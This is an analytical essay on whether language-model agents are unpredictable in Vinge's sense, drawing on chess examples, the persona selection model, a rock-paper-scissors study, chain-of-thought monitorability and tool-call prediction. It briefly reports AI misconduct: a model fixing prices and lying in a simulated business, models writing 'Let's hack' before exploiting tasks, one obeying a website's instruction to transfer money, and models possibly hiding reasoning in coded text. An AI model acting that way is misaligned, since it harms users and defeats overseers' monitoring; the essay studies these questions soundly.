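# Are Current Language-Model Agents Unpredictable in Vinge's Sense?

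## What Vingean unpredictability means and how to test for it

Vingean unpredictability occurs when an observer cannot predict what a more capable agent will do but can predict, with more confidence, the outcome of its actions. In the standard example, a weak chess player facing a world champion has little idea which move the champion will make next but very little doubt about who will win. The term is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, and writers on AI safety use it to describe what people can and cannot know beforehand about machines that outperform them. The obvious candidates today are the language-model agents of 2025 and 2026, programs that work through a task by writing text and operating software with little supervision. Whether the term fits them depends on what it requires, which is less obvious than the chess example suggests.

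Vinge ran into this problem as a writer. He never wrote the sequel he thought important, about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell sent a rejection that began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, an article in an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment, reprints Vinge's account and the lesson he drew, which was to keep the superhuman character offstage, or show him as a child, in disguise, or senile. The law is that characters cannot be much smarter than their authors. Authors can cheat a little by planting the means of a solution three chapters early or by declaring that a plausible plan works. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, but this only makes the character faster, and a character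 who thinks better is still very hard to write.

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, extended the difficulty from fiction to history. He wrote that science-fiction writers trying to extrapolate technology had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Taken literally, this means that nothing beyond the wall can be predicted, and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, collects objections to that claim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought one could predict quite a lot, for instance that a superintelligence would spread through space, or that competing agents would behave in economically rational ways. Michael Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics exclude at least some futures. These objections don't refute Vingean unpredictability, which is the weaker claim that an observer can't predict the exact actions but can have some knowledge of where they lead.

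### Vinge's Principle

The modest claim rests on Vinge's Principle, the idea that if you could predict exactly what a more capable agent would do, you would be as capable yourself. The usual illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. Anyone who always knew Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. Its programmers were not that strong at chess, so in building it they gave up the ability to foresee its moves. They still knew how the program chose its moves and that it would steer towards positions it rated as wins.

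Yampolskiy gives a proof of the principle by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict all the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. That person could make the same decisions and would then be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. The proof rules out only accurate prediction of all the decisions. Yampolskiy grants that better-than-random prediction remains possible, and the proof does not establish how much better it could be. The proof is consistent with an observer who guesses most of a champion's moves but misses the few that decide the game, and also with one who guesses almost none.

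The principle has two other limits. First, Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts it to domains too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, any adult can learn the best moves, so even a far more intelligent opponent can't make a better move that the adult didn't foresee. Second, whether the principle holds can depend on the observer's time and tools. A reader of the same article objected that anyone could get Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its calculation by hand, but conceded that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. The objection is fair, and the article partly anticipates it by referring to prediction "without machine aid".

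### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

An observer who cannot foresee a strong player's moves can still predict that the player will probably win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI-safety researcher who did most to develop Vinge's remark into an argument, illustrates this in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) with a weak amateur who tries to predict the moves of both Kasparov and his opponent, a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. The amateur can only guess the move that looks best to him, so in any given position he would guess the same move for either player. But because he believes Kasparov is stronger, he puts more probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won. That is a real prediction, because many possible final positions would refute it.

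A second example distinguishes this kind of unpredictability from mere randomness. Yudkowsky first told it about Kasparov, and Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* retells it about Deep Blue. The example requires a measure of surprise. If an observer gives an event probability p, the observer's surprise when it happens is −log₂ p bits, which is one bit for a probability of 50% and two bits for 25%.

Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an observer who has no idea which it will play gives each a probability of 5%. Whatever Deep Blue plays, the observer's surprise is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. These probabilities are crude but well calibrated, because events given 5% should happen one time in twenty, and exactly one of the twenty moves happens. Now suppose an imaginary player, RandomBlue, replaces Deep Blue and draws each move at random from the observer's probabilities for Deep Blue. The surprise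 is again 4.3 bits. Over 40 turns with 20 options each, either player produces about 173 bits, so the observer can't tell from surprise alone which one was playing.

Yet the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

According to Arbital, the observer can hold the same beliefs about each move by Deep Blue and RandomBlue, but opposite beliefs about the game, because he lacks logical omniscience, which means knowing every consequence of one's own beliefs. The rules of chess and the position on the board determine which moves are good, and the observer knows both, but he cannot work out the answer. Deep Blue gets closer to the answer, so its choices reflect facts about the position that the observer has not managed to compute, while RandomBlue's choices reflect only his guesses. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, explains that standard decision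 theory has trouble with such cases because it assumes logical omniscience, and a logically omniscient reasoner who believes that an agent will act well also knows which actions the agent will take.

If the observer gives every move a 5% chance, all moves are equally surprising. The argument is stronger when his probabilities are uneven. Suppose he gives 50% to an obvious recapture, 1% to a queen sacrifice that looks ruinous, and divides the remaining 49% equally among the other eighteen moves. His average surprise falls to about 3.1 bits for both opponents, and the sacrifice carries 6.6 bits whichever of them plays it. But if Deep Blue plays it, that is bad news for him, because the program has presumably seen that the sacrifice beats every alternative, including the recapture he thought best. If RandomBlue plays it, the program has picked a bad move at random, and he can expect to win sooner.

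Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the distance between an observer's beliefs before and after an event. He offers as a rule of thumb that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between the two parties. RandomBlue is a counterexample, because it plays worse than the observer but surprises him exactly as much as Deep Blue does. Bayesian surprise also ignores the direction in which beliefs shift, so a large shift towards "I am losing" counts the same as an equally large shift towards "I am winning". That direction distinguishes the unpredictability of intelligence from what Yudkowsky, in a remark Yampolskiy quotes, calls "the noisy unpredictability of a random number generator".

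### Three conditions

Neither Yudkowsky nor Arbital turns the argument into a test that someone could run on an actual agent. The following three conditions are an interpretation of it, and the wording is not theirs:

1. The observer predicts the agent's actions poorly.
2. The observer predicts the outcome better than the actions.
3. Actions that surprise the observer turn out better than the observer expected.

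The first two sort cases into four kinds, all of them familiar from ordinary life.

| | Outcome predictable | Outcome unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Actions predictable** | A bus on its usual route. Passengers know every turn and where the bus will end up. | A cook making a first soufflé. The recipe gives every step, but the soufflé may collapse. |
| **Actions unpredictable** | A friend driving a visitor to the airport through a strange city. The visitor cannot guess the turns but expects to catch the flight. | A novice trying to revive a dead car engine. Nobody can say what he will try next or whether the car will start. |

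The airport drive, from *Belief in Intelligence*, is the Vingean case. The soufflé is an example of the inverted pattern, in which an observer can predict the steps but not whether they will succeed.

The second condition is easy to satisfy without knowing anything about the player. An observer choosing between "win" and "loss" will be right more often than one choosing among twenty moves, simply because there are fewer answers. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* made a related complaint about claims to predict physical processes, which was that being 99.9999% sure of an outcome that covers 99.9999% of all possible states amounts to knowing nothing. It is fairer to compare how much of the initial uncertainty the observer has removed. If he gives each of twenty moves a 5% chance, he has removed none of the 4.3 bits. If he gives Deep Blue a 95% chance of winning, and we leave draws aside,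 he has reduced the uncertainty about the result from 1 bit to 0.29, or by about 71%.

The third condition also needs a baseline for "better". The natural one is the result the observer would expect if chance had forced the same action on the agent and the agent had then carried on as usual. Suppose the observer would give Deep Blue a 60% chance of winning after a coin toss imposed a queen sacrifice on it, but Deep Blue wins 97% of the games in which it chooses such sacrifices. That gap is the evidence that something selected those moves for their results. With RandomBlue there is no gap, because chance did impose the move.

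Random error fails the third condition for the same reason. An agent's occasional slips will surprise the observer, but they aren't selected for quality, so on average they do no better than the baseline. Real agents presumably mix slips with insights. If half of an agent's surprising actions were slips that succeeded 60% of the time and half were insights that succeeded 97% of the time, the average would be 78.5%, comfortably above the baseline. An agent can therefore meet the third condition while making many plain mistakes, so it matters how far the average is above the baseline, as well as whether it is above it.

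A single surprising move settles very little, because the third condition concerns how surprising actions turn out over many cases. An observer's feeling that a strange move must be deep can't replace counting those outcomes. Near the end of the first game of its 1997 match against Kasparov, Deep Blue was in a clearly worse position. Murray Campbell, one of its engineers, told UALR Public Radio (2014) that the program had been calculating a move to prolong the game as long as possible, but switched at the last second to a completely different one. Deep Blue lost the game, and Andy Boyd, of the University of Houston, reports that after the match the designers attributed the move to a bug. He also reports the writer Nate Silver's view that the move shook Kasparov, who took it for a sign of superior intelligence, though Boyd adds that nobody will ever fully know how much it affected his play.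 If Silver is right, Kasparov applied reasoning suited to Deep Blue to a move more like RandomBlue's, which was reasonable given whom he was playing.

Two objections from readers of Yudkowsky's essay help show what the third condition rules out. One reader noted that we cannot calculate a pinball's path but still know that it will end up in the hole, and asked whether that makes gravity a genius. The pinball meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because an unexpected bounce is no better for reaching the hole than the same bounce imposed by chance. Another reader had already largely answered this objection by noting that someone who knows the odds of each bounce can work out where the ball will finish without supposing that it aims at anything, whereas the odds of each of Kasparov's moves do not yield the result of his game.

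The thermostat is the harder case because it meets all three conditions. It holds a room at 20°C, so the occupant can predict the temperature, but cannot predict when the heating will come on without knowing how the weather will change. When the heating comes on at an odd hour, it turns out to have been needed. The reader who raised this example concluded that none of Yudkowsky's examples is strange, because all of them are systems that choose actions to produce a result, and we merely know less about how Kasparov does it.

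He has a point. The three conditions detect an agent whose choices draw on something the observer lacks, which may be information rather than ability. Giving the observer the missing information helps distinguish the two. An occupant who can see the thermometer can predict the thermostat, and an airport passenger with a map and local traffic news can make sense of most of the turns in advance. Kasparov's opponent already sees the whole board and still can't predict his moves. Vingean unpredictability in the strict sense therefore requires that the observer know roughly what the agent knows and still fail to predict its choices. An observer who has overlooked some feature of the task may also record surprises that turn out well, whether or not the agent is more capable.

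### Alice and Bob

Predictability therefore depends on both the agent and whoever is predicting it. Demski explores the consequences with two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice is smarter than Bob in every way, in the sense that Bob believes she knows everything he knows and possibly more. He also expects her actions to serve her goals, which he need not share, at least as well as the best plan he could devise.

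Bob cannot predict what Alice will do, so he can narrow his expectations only by asking what would be good or bad for her purposes. He has little use for a separate model of her beliefs. He would want one to keep track of her errors, but he doesn't think she is making any, so his own beliefs are his best stand-in for hers. Suppose he knows that Alice wants cheese and sees her turn left. He could infer that she believes there is cheese on the left, but he can also conclude directly that there probably is. Demski calls this Vingean agency, meaning that Bob understands Alice purely as a force that pushes towards a goal.

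Now suppose Bob is the more capable of the two, because he can calculate further than Alice or knows more about the house. He sees her turn left, knows that the cheese is on the right, and can explain her mistake. He predicts her turns from the mechanism that produces them and no longer needs to assume that she will succeed. Her Vingean agency has disappeared, although she has not changed. Demski's everyday example is the ant. Someone who knows how ants find food in a kitchen sees little of this agency in them, but can get it back by taking a more naive view, on which ants simply find the food.

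Deep Blue has also partly lost its Vingean unpredictability. According to Arbital's *Deep Blue*, modern programs play much better chess on much less computing power. An observer with one of these programs can spot Deep Blue's errors as it makes them, so when a move surprises him, he no longer has to defer to Deep Blue and assume he has missed something. He still might not predict every move, because playing better chess than Deep Blue is a different skill from predicting its mistakes.

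Demski places a range of Alices between the two extremes, who know some things that Bob does not and lack some things that he knows. One would expect most pairs of people to fall in this middle range, along with any machine whose abilities are uneven. In this range, whether Alice is unpredictable to Bob can change from task to task, or within one task, and a claim that an agent is unpredictable is not very informative unless it specifies the observer.

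### Language-model agents and levels of detail

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts well across a large body of mostly human writing. To make the model write, software draws a piece of text according to these probabilities, adds it to the existing text and repeats. RandomBlue works in a similar way, but it draws from predictions of Deep Blue's moves instead of predictions of mostly human writing. Because the draws are random, two attempts at the same task can differ by chance alone.

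Developers then usually train the model further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the results, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, whether or not a person would behave that way. This second stage matters for the third condition because it selects behaviour for its results, whereas RandomBlue's moves are not selected for theirs.

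A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop. It reasons, calls a tool (such as a search engine or a program that runs code), reads the result and continues. Each tool call with its arguments is an action, and the whole sequence of actions on one task is a run. The outcome is the state in which the run ends, especially whether the agent accomplished the task. The text in which the model reasons before it answers or acts is its chain of thought. Prediction is easier for an observer who reads that text before each action than for one who sees only the earlier actions, so results for the two are not interchangeable.

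Consider an agent asked to repair a faulty program. It might search the files for an error message, open one of them, change a line and run the tests. An observer could try to predict the kind of action ("next it will run the tests"), the exact arguments (which command, with which settings), the overall plan (reproduce the fault, repair it, check) or the outcome (the tests will pass). Prediction can succeed at one of these levels of detail and fail at another. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone visiting a new city, who plans the driving route beforehand but not the individual steps. Predictability also depends on the level of detail in systems without goals. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on physical processes that nobody can forecast in full detail without running them. Some of these processes can be predicted if one asks only about their large-scale behaviour.

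In chess, an observer doesn't have to choose how precisely to describe an action, because the rules supply a finite list of distinct moves. A language-model agent's action is a piece of text, with no such list, and two searches with slightly different wording may return the same files. An observer who has to predict the exact text will do badly even when the agent has almost no ability, which meets the first condition for a reason unrelated to Vinge's idea. An observer who only has to predict that the agent "will look at a file" will do well with almost any agent. The informative level of detail lies somewhere between these, where a different action changes the result.

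Language-model agents also meet the second condition less reliably than chess champions do. An amateur can be confident of losing to a champion because champions beat amateurs nearly every time. On tasks that an agent completes half the time, an observer who knows only that rate has one bit of uncertainty about the outcome, the maximum for a yes-or-no question.

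## The view that imitating people keeps agents predictable

Pretraining rewards a language model for matching what people write, so on this view it mostly makes the kinds of plans people make. If programmers usually deal with a fault by reproducing it, changing the line responsible and running the tests, an agent asked to repair a program will probably do the same, and an observer who knows how a competent programmer works can forecast its plan. An observer could not forecast Deep Blue's moves this way, because it chose them by calculating where they led, whether or not a person would have considered them. If the view is right, language-model agents do not meet the first condition for Vingean unpredictability, which is that the observer predicts their actions poorly.

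### How predicting text produces human plans

At each piece of text, pretraining penalises the model by its surprise at what the author wrote, measured in bits as in the Deep Blue example, and then adjusts the model slightly to reduce that penalty. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose that after a certain error message 70% of programmers rerun the test and 30% search the file. A model that gives these continuations 70% and 30% has an average penalty of about 0.88 bits. If it gives them 90% and 10%, the average rises to about 1.10 bits, because the penalty is much larger when a programmer searches the file. The penalty doesn't depend on which choice is wiser, so if most programmers choose badly at this point, training pushes the model to give the bad choice the higher probability.

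Turning this predictor into something that acts takes very little extra machinery, because its prediction of what a person would write next is already text that the software can output. The AI-safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), points out that people can't turn predictions into actions this way. When someone predicts what a friend will say, he predicts sounds, but saying the same words himself requires commands to his larynx, and there is no simple way to convert one into the other.

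Most of the situations an agent meets are new, so a model that could only repeat memorised passages would be of little use. To predict unfamiliar text well, it has to learn something about whatever produces the text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue correctly only if it has learned how to multiply. Similarly, continuing a story about people and their plans requires some representation of what each character wants and knows. In one story that the pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference.

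### The Assistant as a character

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, use the word "personas" for the characters a model can simulate, and argue that the assistant people talk to is one of them. Developers format a conversation as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's lines much as it would write David's. Post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, then changes what sort of character the Assistant is.

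Stated formally, the persona selection model treats post-training as an update on evidence. Pretraining leaves the model with a range of hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. A training example consists of a request x and a response y, and it strengthens the hypotheses on which the Assistant would answer x with y. This is Bayes' rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

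P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(persona) × P(y | x, persona)

Suppose, for example, that the model initially assigns a 95% probability to the Assistant being careful and 5% to it being malicious. A careful programmer writes insecure code without being asked 1% of the time, and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. After one example of unrequested insecure code, the probability of malice rises from 5% to about 72%. If the user had asked for insecure code, say for a lesson on security, both characters would have supplied it and the probability would have stayed at 5%. Real training makes much smaller adjustments over many examples, but Marks and colleagues describe both effects. Models trained to write insecure code went on to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, and this change disappeared when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code.

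To forecast what an agent will do, Marks and colleagues suggest asking, "What would the Assistant do?" An observer who knows the character's traits and preferences can reason about it as he would about a person. They also expect any dangerous behaviour to have familiar causes, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. They don't know how complete their account is, and they frame that question in terms of prediction. If people fully understood the Assistant, they ask, "would we ever be surprised by how the AI assistant behaved?"

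The insecure-code results support the persona explanation better than they support forecasting. Marks and colleagues describe the results as surprising, and the persona explanation mostly accounts for them afterwards. Someone who inserts security flaws might be malicious, out to sabotage the user in particular, or just sarcastic. Reasoning about people narrows the possibilities to these, but an observer can't use it to predict which one the training will strengthen most.

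The account is also better at predicting an agent's general plans than the details. In one simulation where Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit, it colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. Anyone who has read about business scandals could have listed price-fixing among the likely plans, but would not have known which seller the agent would approach or what price it would propose.

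Language models also make mistakes that few people would make, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it answered no, then yes, and apologised for the confusion. They compare the model to an author who wants to write a convincing character but lacks the skill. These mistakes make a model harder to predict from human behaviour, but they don't make it unpredictable in Vinge's sense, because a surprising mistake fails the third condition, that surprising actions turn out better than the observer expected.

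A coin-toss experiment in the same work is harder to reconcile with pure imitation. The researchers wrote a user's message offering two tasks, a probability question about dice if the coin came up heads and a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it came up tails. The message broke off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while across many versions of the test the pretrained model typically gave the two results about equal chances. An observer who tried to predict what the user would write next would have wrongly expected even odds. The Assistant's preference between the tasks would have been a better guide, even though the message was the user's.

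Marks and colleagues also describe a case in which even an observer who understood every persona would fail to predict the model. Suppose developers trained a model to keep users engaged, and it learned to switch to whichever character held a given user's attention. Each reply would still be something that a character might plausibly write, but the switching would serve an aim that none of the characters had. This is a thought experiment, not a finding, but it shows that a model's actions can each look human without following a plan that a human would have.

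### Imitation and the pursuit of consequences

Byrnes argues that an AI that founded and ran an innovative company for years could not be choosing its actions at random, so something must be selecting the ones that work. He claims that only two explanations for this hold up in practice. The AI may have objectives and search for actions that achieve them, which he calls consequentialism, or it may have learned what skilled people do in many situations and do the same. He thinks today's language models get their abilities almost entirely by imitation. He concedes that this isn't obvious, and other researchers dispute how much reinforcement learning has changed it.

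His subject is whether a superintelligence would be ruthless, but the distinction matters just as much for prediction. If an agent's ability comes from imitation, an observer can forecast its actions by asking what a skilled person would do. That question is not much help when the ability comes from searching for whatever achieves an objective, because the search isn't limited to actions people would think of. This is the Vingean case, in which the observer's best prediction is that the agent will achieve the objective.

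Byrnes is not optimistic about superintelligence. He argues that a system limited to imitation could never get far beyond what people already know. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanity in a similar position invented language, science and industry without any outside training data. Byrnes believes that today's language models could not do anything comparable, and that any system capable of it would need to draw on consequentialism. If he is right, imitation keeps agents both predictable and limited, and agents that got past those limits would also stop being predictable.

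One reader of Byrnes's essay objected that people invent things, so a sufficiently good imitation of people would too. Byrnes replied with the example of Joe, who spends a month learning category theory, a branch of mathematics. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate Joe before and after that month, but not the learning in between, at least not well enough to work through a subject that nobody has invented yet.

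The objection exposes a gap in the argument for predictability, whichever side is right about invention. People choose actions for their consequences, and some do it much better than others. A program that imitated Kasparov perfectly would be as hard for an amateur to predict as Kasparov is. How well an observer can predict an imitator depends on how well the observer knows whoever it imitates. An experienced tax lawyer may be able to foresee how an agent will approach a tax problem, but her client may not, even though the agent learned the approach from other lawyers.

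### Outperforming the people it learned from

A model can also do better than any of the people it learned from without obviously departing from imitation, for example by filtering out their mistakes. Suppose that in each position of some game, every player finds the best move 60% of the time and otherwise makes one of many different errors. A model that has learned these frequencies gives the best move a probability of 60%. If the software picks moves at random according to the model's probabilities, it will play about as well as the players did, but if it always picks the most likely move, it will find the best move every time. This works only when the mistakes are scattered, because if 60% of the players make the same mistake in a position, always picking the most likely move will repeat that mistake every time.

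The other route is to combine what different people know. The training text includes writing by chemists who can't program and programmers who know no chemistry, and a single model can draw on both.

Better-than-human performance doesn't by itself show that an agent has become less predictable. The model that filters out mistakes plays better than any single player, but it always plays the most popular move, so anyone who knows how people usually play will find it easier to predict than a person. A model that combines different people's knowledge can be harder to predict, because the chemist may recognise one half of its plan and the programmer the other, while neither could have forecast the whole.

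### When predicting is harder than writing

In a footnote, Byrnes mentions a counterargument he doesn't accept, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. (GPTs are language models of the kind discussed here.) Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. Whoever writes the page can pick 53 and 61, multiply them, and write "3,233, 53, 61". A model reading from left to right gets 3,233 first and must factor it to predict what follows. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them easily, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product on an ordinary computer.

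Less contrived texts have the same feature. The results section of a scientific paper records what happened in an experiment, so predicting it well may require knowing more about nature than the scientists did before they ran it. An author may also spend days on a passage that the model has to predict in one go. Predicting exactly which mistakes another person will make requires understanding that person very well, but it doesn't require being prone to the same mistakes. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being human, and that it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as people do.

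One reader replied that you can't tell much from a task's difficulty about what a system trained on it will do. For example, nobody infers that people who try to predict winning lottery numbers are nearly omniscient, even though perfect success would take something close to omniscience. The reader argued that people and models both have limited resources and have to use them where they reduce errors most. Reproducing the reasoning that led to a person's systematic mistake is often the way to predict it that takes the fewest resources, and a model that does this ends up thinking somewhat as the person does.

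Another reader made the same point with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move beforehand. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a player without superhuman ability can still win a third of the time by ignoring the message and moving at random.

In the discussion, Yudkowsky explained that he was targeting the claim that a model trained on human text can't become smarter than the text. His critic agreed that this claim is false. The remaining dispute is about how current models get their results. The person who gave the encryption example suggested testing this by asking a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, then asking it to predict the written thoughts of a person working through the story step by step. If the second method gives better answers, part of the model's ability comes from copying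 useful human steps. The reader thought that each method was better in some respects, but that copying human steps was more useful for most economically valuable work. That favours the imitation view for current agents, though it is one person's judgement and not a measurement.

The process behind a model's output may not be human, even when the output looks entirely human. The Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will end. The model represents features of the problem as helical curves in a six-dimensional space and rotates them in a way that amounts to comparing numbers, whereas a typist would look at the margin. An observer can predict the line break without knowing this, because both methods give the same answer, but has less reason to expect them to agree in unfamiliar situations.

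### People and models at rock-paper-scissors

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, compared people and models over many rounds of ordinary rock-paper-scissors. A perfectly rational player picks randomly among the three moves with equal probability, so no opponent can exploit him. To beat an opponent who isn't random, a player has to find the pattern in their moves.

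The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 411 people made 129,087 choices against 15 simple programs, or bots, of varying complexity. Each game had 300 rounds, with three points for a win, none for a tie and minus one for a loss. Some bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would beat the opponent's previous move. Others tracked the player's habits and chose moves to counter them. Wang and colleagues gave four language models nearly the same instructions as the people and had each model play 20 games against every bot, which produced 90,000 choices per model. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and the smaller GPT OSS 120B.

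Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people against the bots with fixed rules. They also found the bots' patterns much sooner, although people eventually won at a similar rate. Neither people nor models did much better than chance against the most complex of these bots. Against the next two most complex bots, people and GPT OSS 120B were also close to chance, while the other three models did better. GPT OSS 120B got worse as its games went on.

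To explain these differences, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite short computer programs and keeps those that score well. Each program received the moves and points so far and gave a probability for the player's next move. The score rewarded accurate predictions and simple code. For people and for each model, the researchers then picked the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one. They treat these programs as hypotheses about how the players chose their moves.

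Each program keeps a record of which moves have worked and another of what the opponent tends to do. The programs differ mainly in the size of the second record. Those for people and GPT OSS 120B only count how often the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors. Those for the two Gemini models count how often each move follows each previous move, which takes a table of nine numbers, and the one for GPT 5.1 uses 27. The extra detail can be decisive against an opponent who usually goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Such an opponent plays each move a third of the time, so a program can predict the next move from the table of nine but not from simple counts.

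The stronger models reasoned more deeply than people in the sense that they kept track of more about the opponent. They did not go further into "he thinks that I think". Every program, human or machine, treats the opponent as someone who isn't modelling the player in return.

The most relevant result for the imitation view comes from using one player's program to predict another. Even after Wang and colleagues refitted the human program's numerical settings to each model's games, it predicted the models significantly worse than programs developed for them. The models' programs also predicted people worse than the human program did. But the programs for the three stronger models were almost interchangeable, with differences of at most 0.017 on a scale where random guessing scores a third.

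So an observer who predicted the models' moves from ordinary human play would have been right about much of their behaviour but wrong about the part that helped them win. This resembles the third condition, but only at the level of averages, because the researchers did not check whether the particular moves that the human program failed to predict won more often. The models were still predictable to some degree. Once it had tens of thousands of moves to learn from, a short, readable program predicted each model better than chance and captured quite well a regularity that the human program missed.

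It is uncertain how far this extends to agents at work. The game allows three moves, the models used no tools, and the human program describes average players. Wang and colleagues expect that expert players would also track their opponents better, perhaps in a different way. The imitation view concerns what a competent person would do, so comparing the models with experts would have tested it more fairly.

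Still, the near-interchangeable programs suggest a practical way to improve on asking what a person would do. An observer could forecast a new agent's behavior from how people handle the task, then correct the forecast using records of how earlier models handled it. Marks and colleagues note that text about earlier chatbots has entered the training data and appears to influence the characters that newer models play, so there is reason to expect this correction to help even if imitation fully explains how agents behave.

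## The view that readable reasoning announces what an agent will do

Language-model agents usually write out their reasoning before they act, so an observer may be able to predict their actions by reading the chain of thought, without asking what a skilled person would do. If an agent repairing a program writes "the error must come from the date parser, so I'll open that file", the observer can expect it to open that file next, even if no programmer would have suspected the date parser. Unlike the argument from imitation, this one could apply to agents that have moved well beyond human habits. But it only works if the agent does its important thinking in text and the text means what it appears to mean.

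### Why hard tasks push reasoning into text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) states the argument most clearly. It starts from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A Transformer passes its input up through a fixed stack of layers, each of which works on the results of the layers below, and information never moves back down within the stack. After the top layer finishes, the model writes one piece of text, which goes back in at the bottom along with everything before it. The model can therefore get a result from a higher layer back to a lower one only by writing.

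This limits how many steps the model can take in sequence without writing anything. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each layer can do one step of a calculation in which every step needs the result of the previous one. The model can finish an 80-step calculation between reading the question and writing the answer, but for a 1,000-step calculation it has to write down intermediate results and continue from them, unless there is a shortcut.

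Korbak and colleagues argue that on sufficiently difficult tasks, a Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that by default people can understand what it writes there. They call this combination the externalized reasoning property. The first claim follows from the architecture, but the second is empirical, because a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because pretraining gives them a strong tendency to use language as people do.

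Models often write down their reasoning even on easier tasks that don't require it. Models about to exploit a flaw in a task have written "Let's hack", and another wrote, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how many such statements were necessary for the task and how many were habit. This matters because further training could remove a habit without making the model worse at the task.

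### A model that predicts its own next tool call

In *SPORK*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026) measured how early an agent's next action becomes predictable, with the aim of saving time. In their tests, agents spent 16–37% of their total time waiting for tools to return results. Software that guessed a tool call early could run the tool while the model was still reasoning.

Bai and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model. As soon as the model had written the first piece of its reasoning, their software copied the text so far and ended the copy with the marker that opens a tool call. This forced the model to name a tool and its arguments without reasoning further. They call this a probe. In the original, the model kept reasoning until it made its own call, and the researchers compared the two calls.

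The probe identified the right tool between 74.6% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The highest figure is the least impressive because it comes from HotpotQA, where the agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia and has only one tool. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, the agent chose between two tools and the probe was right 98.3% of the time. It scored 83.7% on BrowseComp, where the agent searches for and reads web pages, and 99.2% on BFCL, a test of calling software functions. The lowest figure comes from tau2-bench. This is the best test of the five because it has 30 tools across two domains, so a blind guess would rarely be right.

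Exact arguments were much harder to predict. At the start of the reasoning, the probe matched them between 7.6% and 83.9% of the time, and the lowest figure was for GAIA. Bai and colleagues then inserted probes at later points in the model's recorded reasoning on 118 GAIA questions:

| Share of the reasoning already written | Exact arguments predicted |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
| 80% | 61.0% |
| All | 97.5% |

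The probe predicted which tool the model would call when the model had written almost nothing, so the chain of thought can't have revealed the choice. The task and the model's habits had largely determined it already. But the model formed the exact search query during the reasoning, as one would expect if the written reasoning helped produce it.

The 7.6% probably makes the early predictions look worse than they were, because any difference in wording counts as a miss. Probes that missed on GAIA still typically matched the real call for the first 18 pieces of text, though part of that is the fixed format and the tool's name. The probability the model gave to the tool's name was also a useful warning of errors, averaging 0.90 on GAIA when the name was right and 0.46 when it was wrong.

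A probe has to name a tool, so it can't predict that the model will call none. On 11 turns of tau2-bench, the model called no tool. Bai and colleagues judged that on nine of them the probe had produced a correct call that the model should have made. Those nine calls might help a user, but they were wrong as predictions of what the model would do.

When another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, used its own format for tool calls, the probe predicted the right tool only 4.5% of the time, because it tended to predict the tool for the final goal instead of the one for the next step. Bai and colleagues avoided the problem by using another format, so the failure may be due more to the probe than to the agent.

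The experiment's most important feature for Vingean unpredictability is that the model was predicting itself. The probe and the agent had the same abilities and the same text, so there was no capability gap between them (a smaller model matched the arguments less often). Even so, the probe seldom predicted the exact arguments on GAIA before the reasoning had taken place. Bai and colleagues also turned off the random sampling that normally makes two attempts differ. With sampling on, even a perfect copy of the model would sometimes make wrong predictions.

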